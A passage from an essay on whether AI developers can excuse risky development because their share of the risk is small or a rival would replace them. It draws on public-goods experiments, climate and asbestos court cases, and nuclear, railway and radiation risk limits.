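When the risk was 90%, half the groups failed, most of them narrowly, even though success would have left the average member about five times better off than if nobody had paid. People can evidently understand a large common danger and still not share the cost of preventing it.

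The groups facing a 10% risk also failed, but this wasn't a mistake, because prevention would have cost them half of what they owned, which is too much to pay to avoid a 10% chance of losing it. Leaders who put the risk from AI at about 10% can't draw the same conclusion without saying what prevention would cost. If a slower pace cost everyone 2% of what they had and removed the whole risk, even selfish players should want the slower pace.

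The students in Milinski's game knew exactly how much they had to pay. In 2012, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when players are unsure. Their groups of ten could discuss targets and pledge contributions before paying. Groups that knew the threshold for avoiding catastrophe usually reached it, even if they were uncertain how large the loss would be, but cooperation collapsed when players knew only a range for the threshold.

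A simplified version shows why. Suppose each of ten players will lose €15 if their fund falls short of the threshold. If everyone knows the threshold is €150, and the others' payments will bring the fund to €149, the last player can avoid a €15 loss by paying €1. But if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between €100 and €200, an extra €1 lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the player who pays and €1.50 to the group. A selfish player will keep the euro, while one who counts everybody's losses will pay, as Kagan's argument about chickens implies they should.

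AI developers are in the harder version of the game, since nobody knows how capable a model has to be before it could escape control. Barrett and Dannenberg's result suggests that finding out where the danger begins would encourage cooperation more than further evidence of how bad a catastrophe would be. Governments might get some of that benefit by agreeing on a clear limit below the level that is probably dangerous. Companies would then know exactly when they had broken the agreement, although an arbitrary limit would frighten them less than a known danger point.

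### From students to AI companies

Researchers appear to have published no experiment in 2025 or 2026 that put people in a simulated AI race to test the replacement argument, or that measured how replaceable AI companies' staff think they are. Holzmann's studies, among the newest on this excuse, are about carbon emissions.

Company leaders could gain billions of dollars, compared with a few euros for these participants. The larger reward might make an excuse more tempting, but an extinction would also kill the leaders and their families, whereas killing a mouse put the students in no danger. The experimenters also kept choices private. Falk and colleagues paid people in sealed envelopes so that nobody would know who had taken the money for killing mice. A chief executive decides in public and may care about being blamed, or about being admired for winning.

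The most important difference from the AI race is that the rules of the experiments made people replaceable. Participants in the groups of eight knew that one selfish choice would kill every mouse, and traders in the unlimited market knew that others could make any trade they refused. An AI company can only guess whether a rival would take its place, and it may be able to persuade its rivals not to. Participants chose silently at computers, so they could not persuade each other. The experiments therefore show how people behave once they believe they are replaceable, but not whether AI companies are right to believe that they are.

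As a remedy, Ziegler and colleagues recommend limiting how much each trader can trade, because restraint persisted in markets where others couldn't take up every trade that one person refused. They warn that a single limit on the total, with tradable permits, may have the opposite effect, since a company that holds back frees permits for another. For AI, a cap on the computing power each developer may use for training would therefore preserve more of the value of one company's restraint than a cap on the industry's total.

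People who feel replaceable won't necessarily ask for such rules. In another of Holzmann's experiments, some participants had a market to themselves, while others shared it with a second buyer who could buy whatever they left. Sharing the market increased total emissions but did not increase support for a carbon price. When the revenue would go into the general state budget, support was five percentage points lower among those who shared the market. The AI employees who signed July's letter did ask for tools to slow development, but they chose to sign, so their views may not be typical of their colleagues.

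## How courts and safety regulators treat small contributions

Unlike the volunteers in these experiments, who could let a mouse die without explaining themselves, judges have to give reasons for their decisions. They also rarely gain anything by accepting an excuse. Many have heard arguments, often from governments and coal companies defending greenhouse gas emissions, that a contribution was too small to matter or that somebody else would have made it anyway.

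### A small share of the world's emissions

In the best-known case, *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), Massachusetts and others challenged the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. EPA argued that its refusal contributed too little to the state's loss of coastline for a court to hear the case, and that growth in China and India would probably offset any American reduction. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. American transport produced more than 6% of the world's carbon dioxide, and the majority wrote that cutting domestic emissions would slow the global increase "no matter what happens elsewhere".

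To sue in Massachusetts v. EPA, the state had to show only that winning would reduce its risk to some extent. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the four dissenters, thought the connection between new American cars and one state's coastline was too speculative to meet even that standard. In a footnote, the majority quoted a lower court's rule that the more drastic the injury, "the lesser the increment in probability" a plaintiff needs. This is close to reasoning by expected loss. Under that rule, half a percentage point of added risk might be too little to sue over a dented car but enough when the harm is the death of everyone.

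The Netherlands produced only 0.42% of global emissions in 2010, according to the University of Victoria's *Urgenda Foundation v. State of the Netherlands*. Urgenda, an environmental group, wanted the government to cut emissions faster. The government replied that the extra cut would have no measurable effect on global temperature and that the country couldn't solve the problem alone. The Dutch Supreme Court, in *Urgenda v Netherlands* (2019), upheld an order to bring emissions at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020.

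The judges gave two reasons for rejecting the small-share argument. First, the world can emit only a limited amount of carbon before warming becomes dangerous, so every tonne avoided leaves more room, and "no reduction is negligible". Second, if courts accepted the argument, any country could escape its duty by pointing to its own small share or to other countries' inaction, so rejecting it gave the best chance that all of them would contribute. But the Netherlands had to do only its own part, and did not have to make up for other countries' failures.

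In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of older Swiss women challenged the climate policy of a country that put its own share of global greenhouse gas emissions at about 0.1%. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the "drop in the ocean" argument and found that the policy violated the women's rights. The women had to show only that reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of changing the outcome or lessening the harm, not that better policies would have prevented it. This test resembles Nefsky's account of how an act can help without making a difference, but it is stricter because it requires a "real prospect" rather than a bare possibility.

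The International Court of Justice reached a similar view in July 2025, in an advisory opinion on the duties of all states rather than any particular country's share. Columbia Law School's *Responding to EPA's Claim* (2026) quotes the court's finding that the risks "escalate with every increment of global warming". The judges thought science could determine each state's contribution to global emissions. A country seeking compensation would still have to show a sufficiently direct and certain link between another state's wrongful conduct and its own losses. A small share is therefore no excuse for ignoring the duty to cut emissions, but it may affect how much a state has to pay.

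EPA has since returned to the argument it lost in 2007. In February 2026 it repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, partly because it considered them futile. According to EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the standards could have no "material impact" on climate change. EPA estimated that emissions from all American vehicles would warm the world by about 0.037°C by 2100. In the final rule, EPA (2026) also criticized its earlier position that small contributors "must do their part".

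As with the 10% and 10.5% risks, describing the same contribution another way leaves a very different impression. Columbia Law School calculates that 0.037°C would expose about 48.5 million more people to unprecedented extreme heat. American vehicles emit more carbon dioxide than all but four countries, so if their share is trivial, so is that of practically every industry in the world. Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026), in *Eliminating the Foundation*, object that EPA made the share look smaller by counting only one year's emissions from new vehicles. An AI company can do the same by assessing one model at a time. Opponents have challenged the repeal in court. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, 24 state attorneys general also asked EPA in April 2026 to reconsider it.

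### If this mine doesn't open, another will

In disputes over coal and oil, lawyers call the replacement argument "market substitution". The US Bureau of Land Management used it to justify leases covering about 2 billion tons of coal in Wyoming. It reasoned that refusing the leases wouldn't affect emissions, because power plants would buy the same amount of coal elsewhere. In *WildEarth Guardians v. BLM* (2017), a federal appeals court called this assumption irrational, because keeping so much coal off the market would raise its price and some plants would then burn less of it. The judges told the bureau to redo its analysis but left the leases in force.

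Their objection applies to any partial replacement. If a new mine would produce 100 million tonnes of coal and other mines would supply 80 million of those tonnes if it were not built, refusing permission keeps 20 million tonnes in the ground. The mine's marginal contribution is smaller than its output, but it is zero only if other mines would replace every tonne.

In *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019), an Australian company argued that if it couldn't mine steelmaking coal at Rocky Hill, New South Wales, others would supply the coal instead. Judge Brian Preston found that the company hadn't proved this. He added that an unacceptable mine doesn't become acceptable because some hypothetical mine might do the same damage. This second reason doesn't depend on evidence about coal markets, and it resembles the view that an act is still wrong even if someone else is ready to do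 it. He would have refused permission anyway because of the mine's effects on the landscape and the local community.

American officials have also argued that drilling for oil off the coast of Alaska would lower global emissions, since the oil would otherwise come from countries with weaker environmental standards. A federal appeals court rejected their analysis in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt* (2020) because it left out the extra oil that people abroad would burn once Alaskan production lowered the price. A frontier developer makes a similar omission if it counts the benefits of its own caution but not the speed it adds to the race.

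Some courts have accepted the argument that blocking a project would not reduce the total harm. In 2016 the Queensland Court of Appeal upheld a finding that power stations would burn just as much coal whether or not the proposed Alpha mine opened. In 2022, after hearing evidence about a different mine, Queensland's Land Court rejected the same argument and recommended against the project.

The Hague Court of Appeal accepted a narrower version of this argument in November 2024, when it overturned an order for Shell to cut emissions, including its customers', by 45%. The judges agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions. But they reasoned that it could meet the target for its customers' emissions by no longer reselling fuel bought from other producers. Other traders would then take over the business, and people would burn as much fuel as before. This is a good argument about reselling,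 because a reseller adds little to the supply of fuel, but it would be much weaker for a company deciding whether to open a new oil field or train a new AI model.

Sometimes a decision-maker can't prevent a harm because the law gives it no power to do so. In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that a road safety agency didn't have to study the pollution from Mexican trucks that the president had decided to admit. The agency had no legal power to keep the trucks out, so no study could have led it to do so. AI companies can prevent harm from their own models because they are free not to train them.

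The same court gave agencies more discretion in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about an 88-mile railway for carrying crude oil out of Utah. The justices ruled that federal officials didn't have to analyse the effects of the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage, because those were separate projects over which the officials had no authority. The court narrowed what an agency must count and told judges to defer to the agency's choices about the scope of its analysis, but it didn't find that the oil would reach refineries without the railway. If AI companies followed the same rule, they could leave out the risk they add by speeding up their rivals, as Anthropic's ratings already do.

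When courts do examine the replacement argument, their decision depends largely on whether the evidence shows that the replacement would be complete. In *Urgenda*, the government warned that companies would move production abroad, but the appeal court dismissed the warning as unsubstantiated. An AI company held to that standard would need evidence of what a particular rival could build and when. It would often lack this evidence because rivals keep their unreleased models secret.

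### Harms with more than one cause

A person who sues for an injury normally has to show that it wouldn't have happened but for the defendant's conduct. This "but for" test is the legal counterpart of asking whether an act was pivotal. It works badly when several people each do enough to cause the harm on their own. In a Minnesota case from 1920, *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway*, a fire started by a locomotive merged with another fire and burned the plaintiff's property. If either fire alone would have destroyed the property, neither was a but-for cause. The state's supreme court allowed the jury to hold the railway liable if its fire was a substantial part of the cause.

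In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The pellet came from only one gun, but nobody could tell which, so each hunter had a 50% chance of being responsible. Ordinarily, the injured man would have lost, because he had to show that a defendant had more likely than not caused the injury. The California Supreme Court instead required each hunter to prove that he had not caused it, and held both liable because neither could.

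Courts have faced both difficulties on a much larger scale in asbestos cases. Asbestos fibres cause mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears decades after exposure, by which time a worker may have breathed in asbestos at several workplaces. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the UK's highest court considered workers whose employers had all carelessly exposed them. Medical science couldn't identify which employer's fibres had caused the disease. The judges ruled that each employer was liable if it had materially increased the worker's risk.

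Courts later had to decide how small an increase in risk could count. Enid Costello, an office worker who developed mesothelioma, had breathed in a little asbestos at a factory and more from the general air around her home. The trial judge put her risk of the disease at 24 in a million from the general air alone and about 28.4 in a million with the factory's contribution. The factory had raised her risk by 18%, and there was only about a 15% chance that it had caused her disease. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court nevertheless held the company that ran the factory liable, and a statute made it responsible for the full damages. Adding half a percentage point to a risk is more than a thousand times the 4.4 in a million that the factory added.

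Courts relax the test partly because it could otherwise let careless defendants escape liability when others had been equally careless. A worker whom every employer had endangered would get nothing, and the employers' duty to protect workers would have little force where workers needed it most. But judges treat the relaxed rules as exceptions. The defendants in *Summers* and *Fairchild* had all been careless, and British courts have extended *Fairchild* to few other kinds of harm.

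American judges have sometimes ruled that a company's contribution to asbestos disease was too small to make it liable. In *Moeller v. Garlock Sealing Technologies* (2011), a pipefitter had worked with Garlock's gaskets but had also been heavily exposed to asbestos insulation. An appeals court overturned the jury's verdict against Garlock. The judges said that calling the gaskets a substantial cause would be like saying that a bucket of water poured into the ocean adds substantially to its volume. This reasoning comes close to judging a contribution by its share of the total, which favors a company when others have exposed the same person to more asbestos.

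Williams and colleagues use an example about asbestos to warn AI companies of the legal risk of copying rivals with weak safeguards. In the example, a worker spends time at five mines, none of which provides protection, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma. Each mine's operator could truthfully say that its own precautions would not have prevented the disease, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. An AI company might likewise be liable for removing its safeguards even if its rivals had none. A company that had recognised a danger, protected against it and then weakened the protection would also struggle to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

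The analogy has gaps, and Williams and colleagues don't offer it as a full legal analysis. In a misuse case, a criminal's deliberate act comes between the model and the victim, and courts often treat such an act as breaking the chain of responsibility. An AI company might also argue that it wasn't careless because its safeguards were normal for the industry, but American courts have long been suspicious of that defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the owner of two tugboats pointed out that few tugs carried radios for hearing storm warnings. Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable for the cargo lost in a storm, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

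### Limits on risk before the harm occurs

A safety regulator can set a limit on risk before anyone is hurt, and some limits are based on existing systems. Under GAMAB, a principle in European transport named from the French for "globally at least as good", a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The comparison covers the whole system, so designers may accept a slightly worse result in one respect if they make up for it in another.

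This works for railways because existing lines are already quite safe and a new system often replaces an old one. If a new signalling system is as safe as the one it replaces, the total risk stays the same. AI companies usually compete alongside one another, so a new model can add to the total risk even if it is as safe as the others. The next table shows the total yearly chance of a disaster if all systems in use are equally dangerous and fail independently.

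| Yearly risk from each system | One system | Five systems | Twenty systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% |

Every system in the table passes GAMAB. If the first system was very safe, the total risk stays low even with twenty systems, but if the first was dangerous, the rule allows the others to multiply the danger. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. The regulator's standards don't fall when a competitor's safety record worsens, while an AI company that compares itself only with its rivals has no such standard.

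Medical devices show what can happen when nobody has established that the baseline is safe. For many kinds of device, American law lets a manufacturer sell a new model after showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device. In 2017 Carl Heneghan and colleagues traced the approval of 61 surgical mesh products back to two older devices. One was the ProteGen sling, which its maker had withdrawn in 1999 because it was injuring patients.

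Nuclear regulators rely more on absolute limits. In 1992 British safety officials proposed that for people living near a nuclear plant, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 would be intolerable and one below 1 in a million would be broadly acceptable. Between these levels, the operator had to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they were worth. An operator couldn't justify its own risk by showing that another plant was more dangerous. Adding half a percentage point of extinction risk in a single year would expose everyone on Earth to 50 times the upper limit.

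A limit on the risk from each source doesn't limit the total risk. A common international target allows an existing reactor a 1 in 10,000 chance of severe core damage each year. If all of the world's roughly 440 reactors only just met it, the chance of such an accident somewhere would be about 4.3% each year. Many reactors do better than the target, and core damage doesn't always release much radiation. But a regulator who wants to keep the total risk constant has to tighten the limit as the number of reactors grows.

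Radiation rules address small contributions by capping the combined dose a person receives from all planned sources, excluding medical treatment. International guidelines set this cap at 1 millisievert a year for members of the public. Regulators then set a lower limit for each source, such as 0.3 millisieverts a year for a new one in Britain. An operator can't exceed its limit by arguing that its share is small compared with the roughly 2.4 millisieverts a year that people receive from nature on average.

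A European railway standard includes a similar method, which starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children of about 5 to 15, at roughly 2 in 10,000 a year. The standard assumes that people are exposed to about 20 technical systems and lets each one add a twentieth of that rate, or 1 in 100,000 a year. A company could truthfully call this a 5% relative increase, but the increases don't compound, because each is measured against the same fixed baseline. Together they can't exceed the baseline rate as long as the number of systems stays at 20.

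A government could divide up a limit on AI risk in the same way. If it tolerated a yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 10,000 and five developers' risks added up, each developer could have 1 in 50,000. A careless rival would not increase anyone else's allowance, and a sixth developer would need a share of the existing total. But nobody can measure whether a developer has kept to its share at such low probabilities.

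The law also treats some risks as *de minimis*, or too small to matter, despite philosophical objections. American courts judge this mainly by the absolute size of the risk and by what legislators intended. In a 1980 case on workplace benzene, the Supreme Court required the government to find a "significant" risk before imposing strict rules. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from drinking chlorinated water clearly wouldn't qualify, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from inhaling petrol vapour significant. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), an appeals court refused to exempt a dye with an estimated cancer risk of 1 in 19 billion, because Congress had banned all cancer-causing dyes. An added extinction risk of 1 in 200 would threaten everyone, and is five times the level that Stevens thought might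 well be significant.

### What the EU's code allows

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. It permits one direct comparison with competitors. A company doesn't have to follow the code's rules on securing a model against theft if anyone can download a more capable one. As with Google DeepMind's similar clause, the comparison makes sense for theft, but the code leaves unclear whether companies may extend it to other safeguards.

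The code also allows companies to skip some testing if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must know enough about the reference model to make the comparison, and a full assessment should generally have found that model's risks acceptable. In practice, these conditions favour comparisons with the company's own earlier models. They also avoid GAMAB's main weakness, since the company can't use a rival's dangerous model as the standard simply because it is on the market.

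*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that in established risk management, an organisation first sets criteria for how much risk is acceptable and later judges its system against them. The paper warns that some new AI safety practices may undermine such procedures. The EU code requires companies to define their own acceptance criteria, so a lenient company could still start from a high baseline of acceptable risk.

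### Why emissions are an imperfect guide

Judges could reject the small-share argument confidently in the climate cases because emissions add up in a way scientists can measure. A tonne of carbon dioxide has about the same effect on global temperature wherever it comes from. EPA called the effect of American vehicles trivial, but could still estimate it to a thousandth of a degree. Estimates of AI risk differ far more, and contributions to that risk may combine in several ways. "No reduction is negligible" is true of carbon, but not of two AI models that an attacker could use interchangeably. The comparison with emissions is closer for loss of control, where each system may be a separate source of danger.

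The governments had also conceded much of the case against them. The Dutch government accepted that climate change was a grave danger and that it had to help reduce emissions, and in 2007 EPA didn't dispute that human emissions cause warming. An AI company could contest the size of the danger and its own part in it. It also doesn't have the duties under human rights treaties that European judges applied to states. But uncertainty alone wouldn't necessarily excuse it. In *Urgenda*, the judges held that states must take precautions against a sufficiently real threat even if it may never materialise.

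Courts are least able to deter the worst outcomes. A company that could be sued over 20 deaths has a reason to be careful, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.
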